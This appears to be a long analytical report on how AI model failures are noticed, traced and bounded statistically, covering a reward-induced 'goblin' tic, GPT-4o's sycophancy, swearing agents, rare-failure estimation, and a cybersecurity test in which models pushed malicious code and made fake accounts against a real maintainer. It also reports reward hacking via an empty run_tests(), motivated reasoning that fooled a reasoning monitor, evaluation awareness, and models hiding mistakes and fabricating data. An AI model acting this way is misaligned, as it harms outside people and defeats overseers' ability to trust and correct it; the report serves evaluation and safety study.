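If c is 1, "goblin" becomes about 2.7 times as likely both with and without the Nerdy prompt, and Nerdy would still account for about two thirds of all mentions. This is only a sketch, because real training changes every layer of the network and "goblin" may be more than one token. But it shows that we should expect the same proportional rise in both cases if training did not tie the habit to the prompt. A model could learn to use the word only with the Nerdy prompt, but the Nerdy reward did nothing to encourage that,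 because OpenAI never applied it to other responses and so never penalized "goblin" there.

Spread through the shared weights is one route. OpenAI describes another, in which the text that a model writes during training goes back into training:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the responses that score well contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in the responses the model writes during reinforcement learning.
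4. OpenAI uses some of those responses as examples for a model to imitate.
5. The model that imitates them uses the word even more readily.

When new models are trained on earlier models' replies, the increases compound. Suppose the word starts in 1 reply in 10,000 and each round of rewards doubles its frequency. After three rounds, it would appear in 8 replies in 10,000 if each model learned entirely from its predecessor's replies, but in only 2 if every model started from the same examples. Actual growth would be slower than in the first case, because only some of the examples come from earlier models.

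OpenAI searched the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

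Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and extends the ban to all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that OpenAI had posted the text publicly on GitHub with the code for Codex. OpenAI's explanation includes a command that removes the instruction.

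### How strong the evidence for transfer is

OpenAI measured the reward's preference for creature words directly, so that part of the explanation is fairly secure. Its evidence that the habit then transferred from Nerdy training to everything else is weaker. The evidence is the parallel rise in mentions, and OpenAI says only that this "suggests" transfer. Mentions would also rise in parallel if something else affected both kinds of response, such as training examples that already contained goblins from an earlier model, or another reward with a weaker preference for them.

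A cleaner test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare the two under ordinary prompts. OpenAI doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't say how much of the spread came through the shared weights and how much through reused text. This matters for the remedy because removing the reward stops new mentions of goblins from earning high scores, but a model trained on old examples will still learn the habit. GPT-5.5's behaviour is consistent with that, though the Nerdy reward may also have been part of its own training.

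*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) has since studied this kind of spread in small models by training a habit under some system prompts and testing for it under others. The prompts include a string of random tokens, the Codex ban on creatures, and one with the opening words of the Nerdy prompt. Because the experimenters choose which prompts accompany the training, they can measure how much the habit spreads to other prompts, which OpenAI could only infer.

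These habits include mentioning goblins and cheating at programming. In an experiment on cheating, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solves coding problems whose text says that a function called run_tests() will check the answer. The model earns 3.0 points if its program passes the real tests or if its own version of run_tests() runs without an error, and another 0.5 if the code compiles. A model that writes an empty run_tests() therefore scores as well as one that solves the problem. GPT-5.1 learned a comparable trick, using its web browser as a calculator. The experimenters built the flaw into Qwen's reward on purpose, whereas OpenAI put one into the Nerdy reward without realizing it. Both rewards give high scores to unintended behaviour as well as to the intended behaviour.

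### The GPT-4o update

The reward behind GPT-4o's flattery was a more obvious risk. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each, it tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in one model. The changes in the April 2025 update were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. For the feedback, OpenAI turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT into an additional reward signal.

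OpenAI published two accounts of the failure. The first and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Only the second mentions the new reward based on users' ratings. Willison, a programmer who had criticized the first account as thin, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, despite collecting them for a couple of years.

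To see how an extra reward can tip a model into flattery, suppose the training procedure adds up two scores:

R = r_main + w × r_thumbs

Here r_main stands for OpenAI's existing rewards, r_thumbs for the predicted reaction of users, and w for the weight of the new signal. OpenAI has not published its formula, so these numbers are invented.

| Reply | r_main | r_thumbs | R at w = 0.5 | R at w = 0.7 |
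|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.13 |

Training still favours the candid reply at a weight of 0.5, but above 0.6 it favours the flattering one, and every further round pushes the model in that direction. A small change in the weight can therefore reverse what the model learns, even though both scores for each reply stay the same.

Several changes that each look harmless can together make a model flatter users. Suppose the candid reply leads by 0.3 and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. A test of any one change will still show the candid reply ahead by 0.18, but with all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.06. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for its model's sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding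 sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it has no evidence of a general effect.

OpenAI published no audit of these rewards like the one it later carried out for goblins. It could have retrained the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and measured how much each version flattered users. The new signal is a plausible main cause, but without such a test, nobody outside the company can say how much each change contributed.

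### Why OpenAI released the update anyway

In the trial with real users, OpenAI judged the update partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had just trained the model to earn. A good result therefore mostly confirmed that the training had worked. If the ratings were a poor guide to what was good for users, the trial had the same flaw as the reward, and testing more users would not have fixed it.

The offline evaluations looked good too, but none tested for sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related subjects, such as models mirroring their users and users' emotional reliance on them, but had not yet made that research part of its release process. Nobody had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

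OpenAI trusted the good results over its testers' unease, and now calls that "the wrong call". Willison thinks the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and the user trial outweigh its testers' concerns. That judgment benefits from hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they often had, their unease about this one was weak evidence, and always acting on such unease would have blocked good updates too.

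The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A year later, OpenAI also used a system prompt change as a stopgap for GPT-5.5's goblins.

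OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as reasons to stop a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference, so it promised to explain even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

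A test for sycophancy would not have found ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which appeared later that year. More time with testers might have found it, as it did with GPT-5.5, but by then OpenAI's staff already knew about the habit.

### Models that swear while they work

Many AI models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and write reasoning to themselves as they go. In November 2026 Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, reported on this reasoning for one Thinking Machines model in *Inkling 2 Small*. In 50 of 2,655 runs, each a single attempt at a task, the model wrote "fuck" or a variant of it, a habit that few users could have noticed.

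Inkling 2 Small wrote the word 316 times, but 241 of those uses came from two runs that got stuck repeating themselves. In one, a reply of more than 500,000 characters cycled through the same few sentences, much as Gemma 4 did with its constellations. The other 48 runs contained 75 uses, some of which made sense in context. For example, the model wrote "I KILLED IT MYSELF" when it found, while modelling a crack in silicon, that its own cleanup command had been stopping its jobs.

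The swearing occurred mostly in long runs. Vals AI found none in runs of under 100 steps, but found it in 29 of the 370 runs with 500 steps or more (nearly 8%). A benchmark of short questions would not have revealed it, nor would one that checks only the final answer.

Five days later Vals AI published a wider search, *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (2026), which covered 102 models, 21 benchmarks and 200,353 runs. It also counted milder words, including "wtf", and 14 models had used at least one. Charter 97's *ИИ начал ругаться матом при решении сложных задач* (2026), a Belarusian news report, gives the total as 635 cases. If each case is one run, that is about 0.3% of the runs.

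| Model | Developer | Runs with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Xiaomi | 8.2% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 4.8% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | Xiaomi | 4.5% |
| Ember-1 | Fireworks | 1.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 0.5% |
| Nine other models | Various | 0.04% to 0.4% |
| The remaining 88 models | Various | 0% |

The two models from Xiaomi, a Chinese company, together account for 403 of the runs with swearing. Half of the runs in which MiMo V2.6 Pro swore came from ProgramBench, a test in which the agent receives a finished program and has to write one that behaves identically. The model swore in 133 of its 198 attempts at this test, usually with "wtf", and in about 4% of its other runs. The percentages in the table therefore depend heavily on which tasks Vals AI set.

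All 14 models were released on or after 16 July 2026. (TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) says they were trained after July, which can't be right for a model released in mid-July.) The 44 models released earlier never swore in 60,949 runs, although Vals AI received too little reasoning from 23 of them to be informative.

Xiaomi's models provide the best evidence of a change in how often models swear. MiMo V2.5 Pro, from April, did not swear in any of 198 runs on a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 4, while its successor swore in 19 of 198. On another benchmark, the figures were 0 of 140 and 42 of 260. Still, 44 of the 58 newer models never swore, so only some recent models have this habit. The habit is also not entirely new, since TechSpot mentions a bug report from December 2025 in which Claude, faced with a broken coding challenge,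 wrote "fuck this".

### Whether swearing goes with failure

According to TechSpot, runs with profanity succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs. The 12% appears to come from a small group of runs. Vals AI had grades for 33 runs in which a model other than Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck", and four succeeded.

In Vals AI's report on Inkling 2 Small, swearing is associated with failure. Of the 48 graded runs that contained swearing, 46 failed, compared with about 75% of all graded runs. If swearing and failure were unrelated, at least 46 of the 48 would fail by chance only about once in 7,000 times, assuming that the runs were independent. The report nevertheless says that swearing "doesn't predict failure". Swearing would make a poor alarm, because 96% of the failed runs contained none.

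The connection between swearing and failure may come from the tasks. A long, hard task gives a model more opportunities to swear and more ways to fail, so the two would be correlated even if swearing were unrelated to how a particular attempt was going. A tester could remove this effect by taking the same model's attempts at the same task and comparing those that contain swearing with those that don't.

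The models also swore at different points in a run. Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" in 112 steps, 95 of them in the second half of the run, which would fit the word appearing after everything else had failed. MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote it in 35 steps, and 24 of those came in the first half, usually just after a check had failed.

Users rarely see any of this, and the model did not write "fuck" in a message in any of those 33 runs. A few reports describe swearing in ordinary chats. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes a conversation about an animated series in which ChatGPT used the word unprompted. The writer's colleagues and people on Reddit had noticed the same. But the writer had already used "God damn" in that conversation, so ChatGPT may have been matching the tone of the prompt. Vals AI's 14 models include none from OpenAI, and the two habits are connected only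 by the words used.

### Possible causes of the swearing

Nobody has established why the models swear. Connor Frank, who wrote both of Vals AI's reports, told reporters that he does not fully understand it. According to TechSpot, his working theory is that developers now train models on harder tasks. *Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026) describes the theory in terms of longer tasks for agents. Models first learn from text by people, who often swear when they are stuck. Post-training normally suppresses this, but a model that spends more of its training stuck may return to swearing.

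The theory has to explain why MiMo V2.5 Pro and V2.6 Pro behaved so differently on the same benchmarks, where both must have reached dead ends. The difference presumably comes from how Xiaomi trained them. If the reward depends only on whether the final result is correct, it doesn't directly discourage swearing in the reasoning. But it should discourage swearing a little if attempts with swearing fail more often than other attempts at the same task. So the theory is better at explaining why swearing would survive training than why training would increase it.

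Swearing might instead be a side effect of rewarding something else, as the goblins were a side effect of rewarding playfulness. The American company Fireworks made Ember-1 by training Kimi K3 further, to match K3's results with about 40% fewer reasoning tokens. Ember-1 swore in 31 of 1,676 runs, nearly four times K3's rate of 19 in 3,771. Perhaps training for brevity produces clipped, excitable notes, and "wtf" is a short way to record surprise. This is a guess from one pair of models, which may not have attempted the same mix of tasks.

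Models could also have learned to swear from one another, if companies train on each other's output. DeepSeek's smaller model apparently acquired R1's political bias this way, from R1's replies. Vals AI's dates fit this explanation, since Kimi K3 was the first of the 14 models released, but they fit equally well with several companies adopting similar training at about the same time.

Models' prose has also become harder to read, a change that more users have noticed and that may have a similar explanation. Thomas Hikaru Clark, Matias Martin and Kyle Mahowald think developers increasingly train models for mathematics, code and reasoning, where dense text is an advantage, according to *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026). On this view, the models then write just as densely to people.

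*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compared models' sentences with paraphrases and found that leading models overuse several constructions known to slow readers down, including rare sequences of words, nouns turned into verbs, and inanimate subjects. The effects were smaller in essays than in conversations, and they varied between models. The comparison is good evidence that the models write this way. To show that training with rewards for correctness and brevity is responsible, someone would have to measure the same features in one model before and after that training.

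## How failures were noticed and traced

The table compares ten of the failures described so far, in order of date.

| Failure | Who noticed first | Time until the developer confirmed it | Cause | Could a test before release have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens, 2023 | Outside researchers | No confirmation known | Tokens rare in training | Yes, by asking the model to repeat every token |
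| Bing's long chats, 2023 | Users | About a week after launch | Two suggestions | Yes, with long conversations |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Expert testers, then users | Three days | Several training changes together | Yes, with a test for sycophancy |
| Grok's outbursts, 2025 | Users | Hours to days | Changes to its instructions | No, the changes came later |
| Claude's server bugs, 2025 | Users | About a month | Three software faults | No, the weights were sound |
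| Seahorse loops, 2025 | Users | No confirmation known | Probably a missing token | Yes, if someone had thought to ask |
| DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, 2025 | A security company | No confirmation known | Unknown | Yes, by varying who the code was for |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | Users and staff | At once, but about four months to find the cause | A reward for playfulness | Yes, by comparing word counts with the previous model |
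| Claude Code's decline, 2026 | Users | About a month | Three product changes | Only in part |
| Swearing agents, 2026 | A benchmark company | No confirmation known | Unknown | Yes, by reading the reasoning in long runs |

In eight of the ten cases, people outside the company noticed the failure first. Developers confirmed a problem fastest when a single reply could show it. One answer about baseball showed that something was wrong with Grok, whereas the faults in Claude's servers and in Claude Code only made good replies less frequent.

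In seven cases, a tester who already knew what to look for could have produced the failure before release. But nobody had a reason to ask about seahorses, for example, rather than any number of equally odd subjects. Testing before release could not have caught Grok's outbursts or the server bugs, because those faults did not exist yet.

These ten failures are not a random sample. People share replies that are funny or offensive, but a subtly wrong calculation may never attract attention. OpenAI and Anthropic appear often partly because they have many users and publish detailed accounts of what went wrong. The table also leaves out failures that developers fixed before release, so it can't show what share of failures the tests catch.

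### Reports from users and staff

Complaints are hard to interpret because even a model with no fault fails sometimes. Suppose a programming agent fails at 20% of tasks and a fault raises that to 25%. Someone who gives it 20 tasks a day will see an average of five failures a day instead of four. But even without the fault, that person would see five or more on 37% of days.

The company will receive complaints even when the agent is healthy. If 100,000 people each give the healthy agent 20 such tasks in a day, about 1,000 of them will see nine or more failures, and some will reasonably conclude that the company has made the agent worse. The company therefore has to look for a rise in complaints, but complaints also rise when more people use the product or when they read each other's posts.

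Users also reveal problems without filing a complaint, for example by telling the model that it has ignored their instructions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to look for such reactions in real conversations and work out what went wrong. This can find failures that nobody has thought to test for, but it depends on users noticing them, so it may miss problems such as a hidden security flaw in a program the model wrote.

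### Comparing groups of conversations

Once engineers suspect a problem, they can group users' conversations with a released model by server, model version or system prompt and compare the groups. OpenAI traced the goblins to the Nerdy personality this way.

Suppose a fault affects 1% of requests and doubles their failure rate from 10% to 20%. The overall rate rises only to 10.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual threshold for statistical significance, engineers would need to grade about 1.4 million replies from before the fault and as many from after. If they already know which requests are affected, they need to grade only about 200 replies to those requests from each period.

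Investigators usually don't know in advance which groups to compare, so they try many ways of dividing the traffic. Some groups will stand out by chance, as some of CrowdStrike's phrases could have. Investigators can check for this by testing any suspicious group again on new conversations. Groups may also differ in more than one way, as Nerdy did in both its instructions and its training, so comparing them shows where to look but doesn't establish the cause.

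Developers can also search old records for a failure they already know about. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The search missed some transcripts from runs with internet access, which turned out to contain a fourth incident.

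Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but not strong evidence that the search misses few incidents. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

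### Removing one change at a time

If a problem began after a set of changes, engineers can undo the changes one by one. Anthropic did this with the lines of Claude Code's system prompt. When there are many changes, it is faster to undo half of them, see whether the problem remains, and repeat with the half that contains the cause. This finds one bad change among 64 in six rounds.

Getting a reliable answer in each round can take many replies. One test of the system prompt showed a drop of 3%. If that means a fall from 80 to 77 correct answers in 100, engineers would need about 2,900 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They could use fewer if both versions answered the same questions.

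A failure is harder to trace when several changes cause it together. In the invented example of GPT-4o, three changes each looked harmless alone, but together they made the flattering reply win over the candid one. Removing any one of them from the finished model would make the candid reply win again, so each would look like the cause. Engineers need to test adding each change alone as well as removing each one to discover that the changes cause the problem together.

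Failures are also easier to trace to a prompt than to training, because editing a prompt takes seconds but removing a reward signal means training the model again. That may be why xAI could say which lines of Grok's prompt were responsible, while OpenAI did not publish a similar breakdown for GPT-4o.

### Replaying a situation with the facts changed

A failure late in a long task may depend on everything before it. Investigators can restart the model just before it went wrong, change something in its prompt, and see whether it behaves differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this after an incident in its cybersecurity testing in July 2026.

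AISI ran a challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, a model took action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI found that no harm resulted.

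The incident happened during an evaluation with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off, so it doesn't show what Mythos 5 does in ordinary use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the challenge's instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which made it very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules.

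In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used compaction, in which software replaces a task's history with a summary when the task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns, while another program, which had no internet access, invented the results of its actions. In separate runs, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

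With about four pieces of added information, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the test. But the added information did not reduce its attacks, and with all 16 pieces it continued the attack in every run.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%. The explicit order stopped most of the attacks, while facts about who would be harmed had no measurable effect. It is still worrying that the order sometimes failed. The researchers note that such an order would normally be in the system prompt or the user's message, where it might have worked better than in a summary.

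Six of the seven models in the experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

These replays don't measure how often a model would start such an attack, because every model began with a summary of Mythos 5's work, at a point where it had already prepared the malicious code. GPT-5.5 often continued from there, but it never delivered an attack in 100 other simulated scenarios where it had to choose that course itself. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that recognizing the harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never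 stopped once they had begun. Gemma's spirals were also easier to prevent than to stop.

### Asking a model what it would do

A tester who had only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have expected it to stop. Asking a model about a task and giving it the task are different prompts, so its answer is weak evidence of how it will act. Anthropic found the same mismatch in a business simulation, where Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices although it had earlier called it unethical.

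Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they can't test this without details of the training. A simpler possibility is that the question makes the model consider something it would otherwise have ignored. Across the models, only 11 to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Researchers could check this by asking the question first and then letting the same run continue. If attacks became rarer, inattention would be part of the problem.

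The reasons models write while they work are not a reliable guide either. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated. In one case it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the task to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning".

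The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence than it seems. Because the maintainer was real, we should expect most bad arguments to support the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Repeating the questions about a maintainer who really was simulated would show whether the errors always favour continuing. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, which is stronger evidence because it makes a simple lack of ability an unlikely explanation.

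Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. According to Constantin, the company calls the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

Anthropic had already changed how it interpreted a model's reasoning. In July, it described the three incidents from its own exercises as closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. By then, it had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the rest of the history, and these copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

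In one of these incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. Because behaviour varies by chance between runs, a single run doesn't show what a model usually does, even when the model gives a sensible reason for its actions.

A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as an investigator. Anthropic ran the transcripts through a monitoring program that reads a model's reasoning, and the program missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's arguments that nothing real was at stake. Other safeguards that Anthropic uses for released models would have blocked that attack.

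### Automated audits

In an automated audit, one model, the investigator, invents situations for another, and a judge model scores the results. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, the company runs 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 human-written scenarios. The investigator writes the system prompt, plays the user and makes up any tool results. It can also write the beginning of the other model's reply, or go back and try a different approach. The judge scores about 30 aspects of behaviour.

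Anthropic has released two tools of this kind. Petri explores many situations to find different kinds of bad behaviour. Bloom takes a description of one behaviour and generates scenarios to measure how often it occurs. Anthropic tried Bloom on ten models that it had deliberately given odd habits, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from an ordinary model. The ordinary model showed the tenth model's habit about as often as the tenth model did. Because a tester has to describe the behaviour first, Bloom would have been more useful for tracking the goblin habit than for discovering it.

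AISI used Petri to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, as it describes in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Astra attempted attacks on outside targets more often than earlier OpenAI models. This was a success for auditing, though AISI already knew what to look for from the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues give results for eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges:

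| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outside target |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5 gave no such warning. In the behaviour assessment published with the model, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8", but in AISI's scenarios Mythos 5 attempted attacks more than seven times as often. Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs. Anthropic says it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

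Running more sessions of the same scenarios would not have fixed that, and even a matching scenario might not have been enough. In AISI's original test, Mythos 5 acted outside the rules in 21% of runs. The 2,300 sessions covered 1,150 scenarios, or two sessions per scenario, and two independent attempts would have only a 37% chance of revealing a behaviour with that rate. The investigator can go back and try again, which improves those odds, but some of these attacks came after many hours of failed work, which is expensive to repeat.

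The rates an audit finds also depend heavily on its scenarios. When Anthropic built a replica of one of its own incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 1% or less in AISI's test. The ranking was more consistent, with Mythos 5 again the worst at about 80%.

The lower rates for newer Claude models may not mean that they would behave better outside a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models recognized the evaluation. Mythos 5 said it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% rate might not apply to a real network.

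The trend makes audits harder to interpret. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema cites Anthropic's finding that the model internally treated the situation as a test, and let that influence a choice, in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse. A tester could try to find out by running more and less realistic versions of the same scenario and comparing the results.

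### Failures that developers find themselves

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose unintended behaviour by its models. The framework includes six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The cases involve models that hid mistakes and made up data, according to *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI is also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

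The six cases arose in training or evaluation, as the title of Moon's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (2026) indicates, so they don't belong in the table of failures discovered after release. They help fill the gap that table leaves, because the public rarely learns what a developer finds in its own tests. Calculating a failure rate from them would require knowing how many runs OpenAI examined.

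The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI announced it under pressure. Earlier that month, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. They reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised the framework. The public record may therefore depend on what outsiders happen to find, even for failures inside a company's own systems.

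## Estimating rare failures from a small test

A model can pass every trial in a test and still fail after release. Suppose it shows some bad behaviour in a share p of its replies, and a tester collects n independent replies. The chance that none of them shows the behaviour is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in 20 tests of n trials would show no failures, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate when a test shows none. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule is accurate for more than about 30 trials. With only 10, it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

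If a test of 1,000 replies finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 300 in 100,000, and real faults can be much rarer. In about 35 of every 100,000 turns after its release, GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, according to Williams and colleagues. A test of 1,000 representative replies has about a 70% chance of missing a fault this rare. The tester would need about 8,600 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

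A single observed failure gives only a rough estimate of how often that failure occurs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, takes about 10 million trials. A reviewer may also overlook a single odd reply. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would be certain to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 turns, they could therefore rule out only new kinds more common than 2.9 per 100,000 turns, whereas the 3/n rule would have given a limit of 0.4 per 100,000.

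### What the 3/n rule assumes

Trials are independent if the result of one does not affect the next. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that testers typically justify assuming independence by arguing that the system's memory is effectively reset between tasks. That is reasonable for separate chats, but not for successive turns of one chat, because the model reads its own earlier output.

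Repeats of one prompt may not count as separate trials. A tester might send 100 prompts ten times each and see no fault in the 1,000 replies. If each prompt shows the fault either always or never, the 95% upper bound on the share of faulty prompts is about 3%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 separate trials would give.

A representative test draws its prompts from the same mix that users will send. If a model answers a thousand questions in English without a failure, that doesn't bound its failure rate in Thai. The bound also covers only failures that the grader recognizes. If the grader catches 80% of all failures, the bound on the true failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 3.75/n.

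### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass-or-fail test discards information. One model may give in to a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts and another once in a million, and both will usually pass if the tester asks once. In February 2025 Jones and colleagues published a forecasting method that makes use of this difference:

1. Collect m test prompts and estimate the elicitation probability p of each one, either by sampling or by calculating the probability of one particular reply from the model's token probabilities.
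2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Rank the scores and keep the ten highest. With 1,000 prompts, the highest score marks roughly the top 0.1% of prompts and the tenth highest marks the top 1%.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

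The last step gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The conversion in step 2 is needed because a line fitted to the probabilities themselves would eventually pass 1, while the score has no upper limit. The score is −1.93 for a probability of 0.001, 0.37 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.99.

If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds the same amount to the score, which means it multiplies −ln p by a fixed factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the threshold is p = 0.001 for the top 1% and p = 0.01 for the top 0.1%. Between the two, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61, so the forecast is that each further tenfold increase in prompts will also reduce it by a third.

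| Share of prompts above the threshold | −ln p | Threshold p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 | Forecast |

If the tester had sent each of the ten riskiest prompts only once, the chance of seeing any failure would have been about 3%. Yet among 100,000 prompts, we should expect to find one that produces the behaviour about one in every eight times it is sent.

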